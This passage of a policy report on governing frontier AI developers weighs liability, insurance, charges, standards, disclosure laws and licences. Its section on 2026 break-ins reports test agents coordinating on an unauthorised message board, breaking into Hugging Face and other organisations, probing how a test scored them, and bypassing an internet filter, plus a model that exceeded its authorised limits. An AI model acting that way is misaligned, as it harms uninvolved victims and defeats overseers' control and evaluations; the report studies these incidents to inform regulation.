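In the two-developer example, developers are careful without any promise when rushing would win them little extra business, which might be true of a developer with a large lead. Anthropic's remaining promise, to pause only when it is far ahead, therefore applies mainly when pausing would lose it little business. The old promise also covered cases where rushing would win a large share of the market, but nobody could make Anthropic keep it. Anthropic could rewrite the policy whenever it liked, and updated it again in August, according to Eastern Eye's *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors*.

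### Break-ins and pauses in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised. About 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack and concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test scored them, rather than to steal the answers.

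Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In both companies' cases, the victims had no part in the tests.

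Both developers then stopped some of their work. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted hacking tests by outside evaluators and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

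On 20 September an agent in another OpenAI training run got past an internet filter and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would also pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), instead linked the pause to incidents earlier in the summer.

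OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The commentator Zvi mentions in *AI #195* that OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 19 November.

### Why they stopped

In the simplest version of the two-developer example, neither developer holds back while its rival rushes. But OpenAI did hold back, at least for a time, when it paused work on its best models and gave up a launch in the same month that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The market's defenders can fairly point out that no statute required this.

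Customer demand is the most likely explanation for the shelved release. A business that gives an agent access to its files and accounts needs the agent to stay within its instructions. Amodei has long argued that companies want models they can control and understand, and that Anthropic's commercial success follows from its work on safety, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). The successor's very low rate of reward hacking is consistent with this. In *AI #197*, Zvi found the successor less useful in many ways, so OpenAI may have given up some usefulness for reliability, though this is one user's impression.

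Concern about customers explains the training pauses less well than concern about reputation, because few customers would have noticed what a model did during training. Hugging Face had already disclosed the July attack publicly when OpenAI traced it to its own agents, so OpenAI could not keep it quiet. Anthropic announced its own break-ins two weeks after Hugging Face's disclosure, and may have looked for them because of it. But a developer that cared only about its reputation would have had little reason to report an agent's conversation with a chatbot, as OpenAI did in September.

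Fear of the law could also have contributed. The Future of Life Institute describes a growing number of lawsuits accusing OpenAI, Google and others of contributing to users' deaths. By November, a coalition of advocacy groups was suing Anthropic and other developers, accusing them of knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Governments can also act before any court does, so a delay is not always a company's own choice. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models at the US government's request (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*).

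Conscience is the hardest motive to detect, because it shows only when a company loses more from restraint than it gains. The best candidate is Anthropic's refusal to allow the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model, which lost it a contract. Anthropic cited concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. But the refusal may also have pleased its staff and other customers, and some of the institute's reviewers still criticised its military work.

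Several pressures can together make a developer careful even if none would be enough alone. Suppose that after a public break-in, a developer in the two-developer example expects its next accident to cost it an extra 80 in lost customers, 80 in lawsuits and 80 in new regulation. With a 10 per cent chance of an accident, each adds 8 to the expected cost of rushing. Together they add 24, more than the 20 needed to make the developer careful. Without the lawsuits, the other two add only 16, and the developer rushes. So a drafter who sees companies pausing without a specific rule cannot conclude that they would also pause without any threat of law.

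### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The vice-president said that the administration preferred to work with AI companies rather than regulate them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

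Each company agreed to four layers of control:

- It monitors its models during training and use for dangers in areas such as hacking and biological weapons, and keeps them from entering other computer systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
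- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord imposes no new legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and leaves the companies to meet and set standards among themselves. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes a passage saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

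Wang and colleagues concluded from the 2023 promises that such commitments should be precise, suited to the companies making them, and publicly verifiable. The accord goes further than those promises because it calls for an outside assessment of a company's controls as well as its models, and gives directors a defined job. It is still imprecise, because each company can decide what counts as "robust" control. The public also cannot check it, because the reports go to each company's own directors and none of the four layers requires publishing them.

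By early December, no completed audit or common standard under the accord had become public. OpenAI had agreed to let some outside evaluators work inside the company, but it made that promise before signing the accord. On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

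### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. Google and SpaceX, which also develop frontier models, were already listed, but both have other large businesses. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had first proposed, and they opened at $111.50 before falling to about $99, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Anthropic had warned buyers in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". They may have believed this and bought anyway, because shareholders can lose only what they paid and most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

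The prospectus supports several theories about racing. Anthropic warns that a serious accident at any frontier developer could damage the industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, even if Anthropic's models were not involved, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. It also says that using AI to speed up its research may improve its models faster than it can develop safety measures for them, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns of ‘catastrophic threat to humanity’*.

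Anthropic does not offer to give up this method. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi interprets the filing to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless AI speeds up its research, and that it will not slow down alone. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that Anthropic was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that safety might fall behind.

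Ordinary shareholders have little power to push Anthropic either way, because its seven founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A short pause in training would not bankrupt the company either. At the end of September it held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments and owed $69.8 billion on its purchases and leases over the following year. It could cover such payments for nearly two years from those holdings, though not its other costs as well, and it could keep selling its existing models during a pause. The larger danger is that customers would leave for a rival's newer model and Anthropic would then grow too slowly to pay for its later commitments.

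Speaking up for safety can also hurt a developer. According to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, which draws on Politico's reporting, Anthropic's prospectus says that the company's public positions could bring investigations, selective enforcement of the law and worse treatment in government purchasing. Fear of the government can therefore discourage a developer from arguing for caution as well as from taking risks.

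On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe and would remain under human control. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The promise contains no exception for a competitor that is close behind, although Anthropic had written one into its policy nine months earlier. Such statements now carry some legal risk because investors can sue a listed company that misleads them. But such a suit would compensate shareholders for their losses without obliging Anthropic to pause.

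## Choosing between liability, insurance, prices, standards, disclosure and licences

In the two-developer example, rushing earns a developer an extra 30 and costs it 10 on average, so a rule has to raise the cost or cut the gain by more than 20 to make rushing unprofitable.

Liability raises the cost of an accident to the developer by making it compensate outsiders. An accident would then cost it 1,100, made up of its own loss of 100 and the outsiders' 1,000. At a 10 per cent chance, that is 110 on average, so both developers would be careful. But no company can lose more than it has. A developer with only 250 to lose faces an expected cost of 25, so rushing, which brings in 30, still leaves it 5 better off. The break-even point is 300. A developer with slightly more than that to lose will be careful, even though it could not pay for a third of the damage. Liability deters less when rushing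 brings in more. If the gain were 60, the break-even point would be 600.

Compulsory insurance can reach a developer with few assets, because the developer has to pay the premium before any accident. An insurer that can see whether a developer is rushing will charge about 100 for rushing and nothing for care. An insurer that can't see this has to charge the same premium either way, so rushing again costs the developer only its own 10. It would expect everyone to rush and so would charge 100, more than either developer takes in, and compulsory cover would close the market.

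A government can also charge developers directly for rushing. A charge of 100 deters rushing as well as full liability does, and a developer needs only 100 to pay it, but officials have to be able to tell who is rushing. A standard that forbids rushing also requires officials to detect it, and works if the expected penalty is above 20.

| Rule | Expected cost of rushing | Gain from rushing, after the extra 30 of revenue |
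|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 20 |
| Liability, and the developer can pay in full | 110 | −80 |
| Liability, and the developer has 250 to lose | 25 | 5 |
| Liability, but victims win compensation after only one accident in ten | 20 | 10 |
| Compulsory insurance, and the insurer can see rushing | 110 | −80 |
| Compulsory insurance, and the insurer cannot see rushing | 10 | 20 |
| A charge of 100 for rushing | 110 | −80 |

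Disclosure and licences work mainly on revenue. Disclosing that a developer rushes affects it only if somebody reacts, for instance by buying from another developer. A licence has a stronger effect, because a developer without one sells nothing. If A expects the authority to refuse a rushed model three times in ten, it earns 49 on average by rushing against a careful rival, just less than the 50 it earns by being careful. If the rival is also rushing and has its licence, the authority would have to refuse A more than half the time for being careful to earn more.

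### When liability is enough

Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) proposes four tests for choosing between liability and advance regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape being sued, and how much each system costs to run.

Developers usually know more about their models than officials do, which favours liability. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) points out that victims also know when they have been hurt, so a liability system gets information that a regulator would have to look for. This is true of a publisher who finds his books in a model's answers, but less so of rare and serious accidents. Hugging Face had already announced the July break-in when OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible. Developers also don't see their rivals' near misses. A regulator that receives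 reports from all developers can compare them, but one that receives no reports knows less than any developer.

The large developers can pay for more harm than one might expect. Anthropic has enough cash and short-term investments to pay for many accidents of the size Trout calls catastrophes, but it could not pay for a pandemic that one of its models had helped someone start. A young company with a capable model and little money would run out much sooner. Shavell lists several remedies for companies that can't pay, including minimum assets, safety regulation, criminal penalties and making another company pay if it has some control over the first. A law could, for instance, make a large investor liable for accidents caused by a start-up it controls.

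A developer may also avoid being sued because nobody can trace the harm to it. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, imagine a user who asks an AI agent for a report on market trends. The agent starts several other agents, which copy protected material on a large scale. Nobody can sue the agents, because they are not legal persons. The user gave a lawful and very general instruction, and the developer can reply that it sells a general-purpose tool. Mukherjee and Chang want courts to examine the system's goals, predictive abilities and safeguards as evidence of the choices people made in building and using it.

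When developers can escape liability, the usual economic remedy is to raise damages. If victims win compensation after only one accident in ten, courts should award ten times the harm. In the two-developer example, damages rise from 1,000 to 10,000, and the expected cost of rushing is 110 again. But the developer would need more than 10,000 to pay them, so the remedy fails if the company is short of assets as well as hard to sue. *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (Shavell, 2011) recommends using liability fully and taxing only the harm that escapes it. If half of all accidents led to a successful suit, liability would cost a rushing developer 50 on average, and a tax of 50 would cover the rest.

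Administrative costs matter least when choosing rules for frontier developers. Shavell reports estimates that the American liability system spends a dollar or more on lawyers, litigants' time and other costs for each dollar a victim receives. But these costs arise only after somebody has been hurt, while a regulator must pay its inspectors every year. Inspecting half a dozen frontier developers would still cost little compared with a catastrophe, but inspecting every business that builds a product on their models would cost a great deal, and most of the harms from those products are small.

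Together, the tests favour liability for everyday harms and regulation in advance for catastrophes, where victims may be unable to collect and a suit comes too late to help them. A drafter can use both. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that combining them is generally better than relying on either alone when regulators don't know enough about the risk and companies sometimes escape paying. A standard sets a minimum that applies even to a company with no assets to lose, and liability gives richer companies a reason to do more than the minimum.

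### A price or a limit

A regulator who acts before harm occurs can either set a price and let developers decide how much safety work to do, or set the amount of safety work directly. With perfect information, the two approaches give the same result. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Weitzman worked out which is better when the regulator is unsure how much compliance will cost.

Suppose a developer could do up to twenty units of safety work, each costing 1 more than the one before. The regulator expects the tenth unit to cost 10, but it may cost 6 or 14, and only the developer will find out which. The regulator can order ten units or charge 10 for every unit the developer leaves undone. Under the charge, the developer keeps working until the next unit would cost more than 10. It stops at six units if the tenth would cost 14, and at fourteen if the tenth costs 6.

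If every unit prevents 10 of harm, the charge leads to the ideal amount of work in both cases. The order leads to too much work when costs are high and too little when they are low, wasting 8 on average. Now suppose the tenth unit still prevents 10 of harm, but each unit prevents 3 less than the one before. Doing only six units would now be dangerous, and doing fourteen would be mostly pointless. The ideal is nine units when costs are high and eleven when they are low, so an order for ten is nearly right.

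| | Average loss if the regulator orders ten units | Average loss if it charges 10 a unit |
|---|---|---|
| Every unit prevents the same harm | 8 | 0 |
| Each unit prevents 3 less than the one before | 2 | 18 |

The general formula for the advantage of a price over a limit, for straight-line costs and benefits, is

*σ*²(*c* − *b*) / 2*c*²

where *σ*² is the variance of the cost of an extra unit, *c* is how fast that cost rises with each unit, and *b* is how fast the benefit falls. Here *σ*² is 16 and *c* is 1. With *b* at 0 the formula gives 8, and with *b* at 3 it gives −16, which match the differences in the table. Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, restates the rule in words: a price is better when the benefit changes more slowly than the cost, and a limit is better when it changes faster.

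The case for a price applies to many everyday AI harms, such as a chatbot's false statements about strangers, where the thousandth does about as much damage as the hundredth. Keeping a dangerous model from escaping its developer's control is different, because safeguards that nearly work may be worth little more than none. Weitzman gives the example of a river at the point where pollution makes it just unfit for swimming, when a small change in the amount of pollution matters a great deal.

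Two of Weitzman's other points also favour limits for frontier AI. A price has a bigger advantage over a limit when it governs many producers with different costs, because those who can reduce harm at lower cost then do more of the reduction. There are few frontier developers, and they use broadly similar methods. A price also requires someone to measure how much harm or risk each company produces. Weitzman mentions open-pit mines, where nobody can easily record how much pollution seeps into the ground, but an inspector can check whether the mine has installed the required equipment. Similarly, it is easier to check whether a developer has isolated its test agents from the internet than to put a number on the danger they pose.

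The formula does not cover cases where the regulator is also wrong, on average, about the benefits of safety, as it may well be for AI. The regulator would then set both the price and the limit at the wrong level.

### The limit on sulphur dioxide

Coal-fired power stations release sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain. In 1990 the US Congress capped their total emissions and let them trade emission allowances under the cap (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012, *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*). The government gave each plant free allowances, each of which permitted one ton of emissions. A plant that emitted less than its allowances permitted could sell or save the spare ones, and a plant that emitted more had to buy extra. The 263 dirtiest generating units joined in 1995. From 2000 about 3,200 units were under a national cap of 8.95 million tons a year, half of what the industry had emitted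 in 1980.

Instruments measured each plant's emissions continuously, and the owner paid a fine of $2,000 for each ton it had no allowance to cover. An allowance cost $273 in the government's 2004 auction, so complying was far cheaper than paying the fine, and almost every plant complied. Emissions from power stations fell from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, although coal plants generated 25 per cent more electricity. By 2010 they had fallen to 5.1 million.

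Railway deregulation caused part of the fall. Congress had freed the railways to set their own rates by 1980, and it became much cheaper to carry low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana to power stations in the Midwest. Emissions from the plants the programme would cover were already falling before it began. Schmalensee and Stavins attribute about a third of the early reductions to the railways and two-thirds to the programme. But the programme let plants take advantage of the cheaper coal. More than half of the first 263 units complied mainly by changing or blending their coal, and only about a tenth installed scrubbers, which remove sulphur from chimney gases. A law that made every plant install scrubbers might have prevented this cheaper solution.

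Economists also disagree about how much trading saved. Schmalensee and Stavins cite estimates ranging from 15 to 90 per cent of the cost of a conventional rule. In *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits*, Chan, Chupp and colleagues (2017) compared what 761 units did in 2002 with a uniform standard that would have produced the same total emissions. They estimate that trading saved about $200 million that year, compared with earlier forecasts of $784 million to $1.92 billion. They consider their figure a lower bound, partly because it covers a single year and so leaves out the value of saving allowances for later.

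Trading also moved pollution towards more populated areas, because sellers of allowances tended to be in the thinly populated West and buyers in the Midwest and East. Chan and colleagues estimate that damage to health in 2002 was $2.1 billion higher than it would have been if every plant had kept to its own allowances. This figure covers more plants than the $200 million saving, so subtracting one from the other would not show that trading did net harm. The programme as a whole was still worth having. Schmalensee and Stavins put its benefits at $59 billion to $116 billion a year and its costs at no more than $2 billion. Nearly all the benefit came from people breathing fewer fine particles, although Congress had acted for a different reason.

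Most of the gain therefore came from the cap, the monitors and the fine, and trading reduced the cost of achieving it. An equivalent for AI would need something to measure. Regulators can count computing power, but it is an even poorer measure of harm than tons of sulphur dioxide, because one developer may use it for a translation tool and another for a model that can break into power grids. If developers could trade permits for computing, the permits would go to those who expected to earn the most from them, who could easily be the ones taking the most risk.

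### Nuclear power's three private layers

American nuclear power is the closest precedent for governing a few companies that could cause very large accidents. It combined limited liability, industry-owned insurance and inspection by other operators, all backed by a federal regulator.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped liability for a nuclear accident at $560 million, of which private insurers covered $60 million and the government the rest. Companies and their insurers had been unwilling to go ahead with nuclear power without the cap. In 1975, Congress began to replace the government's part by making reactor owners share the liability. The owners and their insurers would now pay up to about $16 billion for an accident. Japan's official estimates of the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster are roughly ten times as high.

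After a serious accident, the arrangement guarantees victims a substantial sum without requiring them to prove negligence. But a cap on liability has the same effect on incentives as a shortage of assets. If the law limited a developer's total loss to 250 in the two-developer example, rushing would leave the developer 5 better off, however rich it was. The Act helped to create an industry and compensate victims, but its cap gave operators less reason to prevent the worst accidents.

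The second layer protected the operators themselves. Cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion, but the owner's property insurance covered only $300 million. In 1980 utilities set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, to cover the cost of buying replacement power after an accident, and mutuals came to insure their plants as well. A badly run plant could now cost every other member money. The mutual insured only utilities that belonged to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and it considered the institute's ratings when setting premiums.

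The institute supplied experienced operators who could walk through a plant and recognise bad practice, expertise that insurers and most officials lacked. But it criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the owner to fix the problems. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, found that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. The institute then wrote a damning letter to the owner's directors, and the company's top executives left. After Three Mile Island, the commission had also put its own inspectors at nuclear plants and imposed new requirements on equipment and training.

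Emergency shutdowns became much rarer over the next two decades, but so many things changed at once that nobody can say how much each contributed. Peach Bottom does suggest that private inspection worked better when a public authority could stop the plant. AI developers would find it harder to copy the institute, because they compete for the same customers and guard their methods. Most American utilities in 1979 were local monopolies, so they lost little by showing each other how they worked.

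### Strict liability and near misses

Under negligence, the usual basis for liability, a company pays for harm only if it took less care than it should have. Under strict liability, it pays for any harm it causes. American courts reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that courts should treat the development of advanced AI the same way.

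The main economic argument for strict liability over negligence is that negligence affects how carefully a company does something but not how much it does. Suppose a developer could release another model with every reasonable precaution, earn 5 from it, and leave a 1 per cent chance of an accident costing outsiders 1,000. The expected harm is 10, so the release does more harm than good. A careful developer would still go ahead under negligence, because it would owe nothing, but not under strict liability, because it would expect to owe 10. Shavell notes that courts find it hard to include research decisions in a standard of care, and the most important decision about a frontier model may be whether to train it at all.

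Neither form of liability can make a bankrupt company pay for a disaster, or compensate anyone if the disaster destroys the courts. Weil proposes awarding punitive damages, which are damages beyond the victim's loss, after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. Suppose that rushing carries a 10 per cent chance of a small accident costing outsiders 100 and a 0.1 per cent chance of a disaster costing them 100,000, and that no developer could pay for the disaster. If courts added 1,000 to the damages for each small accident, a developer that rushed would pay an extra 100 on average, which is the expected cost of the disaster.

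To do this, a court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that had never happened. The US Supreme Court has also said that the Constitution will rarely allow punitive damages far above nine times the victim's compensation, and the award in this example is ten times that compensation. Legislatures could set the sum, but they would need the same estimate. The approach also depends on dangerous models causing smaller accidents that serve as a warning. The break-ins of 2026 suggest that at least some do.

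Congress has more modest proposals before it. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have a bill that would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking incidents, and Representative Lori Trahan has another. Either bill would address the problem of developers and operators escaping lawsuits for one type of harm, but would not settle how a small developer could pay damages.

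### Compulsory insurance against catastrophes

Trout would require frontier developers to insure against catastrophes only, ideally through one specialised mutual. A developer could not meet the requirement by setting up its own insurer. The mutual could inspect its members, set safety conditions, pay for research and charge careless members more. Trout says that his employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, did not fund his research for the proposal.

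Critics of insurance as a form of regulation can cite many examples of insurers underpricing risks to win business, or encouraging customers to tick boxes or hide information instead of becoming safer. A single mutual insurer would have no rival to undercut, which is one reason Trout prefers it. But the companies it was supposed to discipline would own it, and they might all prefer low premiums and few inspections.

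An even harder problem is that no insurer has data on AI catastrophes. Nuclear insurers had the same problem in 1957 and still offered cover, though only $60 million. An insurer can improve behaviour without knowing the exact danger. In the two-developer example, care becomes the better choice once the premium for rushing exceeds the premium for care by more than 20, even if both premiums are badly wrong. But the insurer must be able to see who is rushing, and it must have enough money to pay claims, because victims will go uncompensated if the same disaster bankrupts both the developer and its insurer.

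### Markets for regulation

Hadfield and Clark would make companies buy regulation from private regulators that the government licenses. The government would set a target, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and the private regulators would compete to find the cheapest way of meeting it. In Ball's version, companies could choose whether to take part.

A private regulator could hire specialists at market salaries, but it would also want to please the developers who choose it. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to check results and withdraw licences, much as the threat of a shutdown backed up the nuclear institute. This should work well for self-driving cars, whose accidents are frequent enough to count. But until the first catastrophe, the government cannot tell from results whether a regulator is preventing catastrophes or is just lucky. For the largest dangers it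 would therefore have to judge the regulator's methods, which requires much of the expertise that the scheme was meant to let it do without.

### Disclosure laws

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines for breaches. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and summarise for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar aims but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

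A developer can comply with disclosure laws such as SB 53 and still be unsafe, because it writes its own safety framework. SB 53 bars a company from quietly ignoring its promises but lets it change them if it publishes the new version and its reasons, so Anthropic could still have dropped its promise to pause.

Supporters of disclosure can reply that it makes the other instruments work better. An incident report helps a victim work out whom to sue, an insurer set a premium and a regulator decide what a standard should require. Disclosure can also reassure rivals, which in Fudenberg and Koh's models often helps restraint last. It is cheap and needs little advance knowledge from the government, so it makes a sensible first rule. But it does little on its own about a danger that customers and investors will accept because outsiders bear it.

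### Licences and charters

The most far-reaching American proposal, Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, would require AI companies to get permission to operate. It borrows from the licensing of national banks. Jayapal released it as a framework in October 2026 and has not yet introduced it as a bill. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and a smaller one would need a charter from a new federal authority. Companies would have to renew their charters every ten years.

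High-risk systems would have to pass tests in isolated government facilities before release, and federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown. Executives would certify every three months, under penalty of perjury, that their company was complying. Boards would include a safety specialist, a union representative and an advocate for the public. No company could own both AI models and the infrastructure they run on.

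A licence works before anyone is hurt, even on a developer that has nothing to lose in court. Lina Khan, former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, supports the framework, arguing that banks, drug makers and nuclear operators already have to meet public terms. But regulators of banks and drugs have long experience of how those products fail. An AI authority would have to decide what counts as safe with much less experience, and would face pressure from developers wanting approval and from the professions that Ball expects to lobby against it. A vote in Congress on each large company would make this worse, because members could refuse a charter for reasons unrelated to safety.

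The framework also combines rules that serve different purposes. Testing before release reduces the profit from rushing. Separating models from infrastructure mainly limits market power and might not make any model safer. The framework doesn't define an "AI company", so it is not yet clear which businesses would have to split.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from Representative Obernolte, is narrower. According to Crowell & Moring, it would require safety assessments, incident reports and independent audits, and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Developers would not need permission for each release, so the government would make far fewer decisions. But the Secretary would have to recognise the danger in time, and would depend heavily on the developer's reports if the model was still in training.

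## Deciding whom the rule binds

A hospital that uses AI to answer patients' questions usually buys a product from a specialist company, which has built it on another company's general-purpose model. A rule could bind the specialist, the model's developer or both, and a rule for one company also changes what the other does. Regulating the finished product seems natural because the public uses it and a model's dangers depend heavily on its use.

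### Developers and the businesses that build on them

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies one developer and one specialist. The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for either or both. The developer then decides how much to invest in safety and performance. The specialist sees the result, can invest more in either, and takes the product to market. The developer and specialist split the revenue in fixed shares, and both earn nothing if either walks away.

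Their basic case is easier to follow in round numbers. Suppose customers pay 20 for each point of safety, and the two companies split this revenue equally. A company's cost is the square of the points it adds, so 5 points cost 25 and 10 points cost 100. Without a rule, each company adds only 5 points, because going further would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The product then has 10 points of safety, and each company makes a profit of 75 from them. Both also make money from performance, which the minimums below do not affect.

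Now suppose the law forbids the specialist to sell anything with fewer than 8 points, which is below the 10 the product already has. The developer now knows that the specialist must reach 8 points even without its help. If the developer does no safety work, the specialist adds all 8 points and the developer collects 80 at no expense, which is better than 75. The specialist spends 64 on the work and is left with only 16, but its income from performance keeps it in business. The law therefore lowers the product's safety from 10 points to 8.

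| Minimum | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Total safety | Developer makes | Specialist makes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 10 | 75 | 75 |
| 8 for the specialist | 0 | 8 | 8 | 80 | 16 |
| 10 for the developer | 10 | 5 | 15 | 50 | 125 |
| 10 for the developer and 20 for the finished product | 10 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 100 |

In this example, any minimum between 7.5 and 10 that binds only the specialist lowers safety. A somewhat higher minimum raises safety, but the developer still leaves all the work to the specialist.

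Minimums for both companies can make both richer. If each has to add 10 points, each makes 100 instead of 75. A simple promise would not be enough, because once the developer had added its 10 points, the specialist could add only 5 and make 125, leaving the developer with 50. The developer would expect this and hold back. A law that binds both companies prevents this by requiring the specialist to add its 10 points too.

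Laufer and colleagues prove that both effects occur in a broad class of cases with costs of this kind, if the market already rewards some safety and safety work doesn't interact too strongly with performance. In their simulations, the rule still backfired when the companies negotiated their shares after the regulator announced it.

The backfiring doesn't occur in Tsoy's model of a provider and several competing agencies, probably because the companies divide the money differently. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the developer takes a share of revenue, so it loses nothing when the specialist's costs rise. In Tsoy's model, the provider negotiates its fee after doing its safety work, and an agency that has to make up for poor work will pay less. A drafter should therefore find out how developers charge. Many sell access at a published price for each unit of text, and a small business has little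 chance of negotiating a discount on the grounds that the model needs more safety work.

Both models also assume that the specialist can supply whatever safety the developer leaves out. A specialist can stop a hospital chatbot from recommending dangerous doses, but it can't stop an AI system from breaking into other companies' computers during the developer's own tests, or guard the weights on the developer's servers. Only a rule for developers can prevent those harms. For harms that arise in use, the model supports minimum safety levels for both companies, set higher than they would choose without a rule.

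### Size thresholds

A law regulating AI developers has to specify which ones it covers. American bills usually start with the computing power used to train a model. Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and adds duties as a company's revenue and AI spending rise, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

| Company | Test | Main duties |
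|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, and undergo a yearly independent audit |
| Very large frontier developer | Has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier to assess its safety continuously |

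California's SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Utah's bill HB 286 had the same two thresholds, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The EU's computing threshold is one-tenth as high.

One complaint about these tests is that they exempt small companies that may be dangerous. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist co-founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars while planning to sell nothing until it had built a superintelligent system. If such a company trained a model above the computing threshold, the FRONTIER Act would require it to publish a report when it released the model and to report serious incidents. It would not need a safety framework or an audit, because it had no revenue. Companies with little revenue often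 have few assets too, so liability may not deter them either.

A capable model can also fall below the computing threshold. DeepSeek-V3 rivalled leading American models when it came out in December 2024. Its developer's technical report implies that training took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a thirtieth of the American threshold. Better methods keep reducing the computing needed for a given level of capability. The FRONTIER Act would let the official in charge raise its thresholds by regulation, but the summary mentions no power to lower them.

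The opposite complaint is that rules with thresholds protect large companies from smaller rivals. Suppose a safety framework, an audit and the staff to manage them cost $20 million a year. Anthropic took in that much about every four hours in the first nine months of 2026, but it would be 4 per cent of revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million and 40 per cent for one with $50 million. A company just below a threshold would therefore have a reason to stay there. This matters less under the FRONTIER Act, because a company that has spent $1 billion on AI can probably afford an audit.

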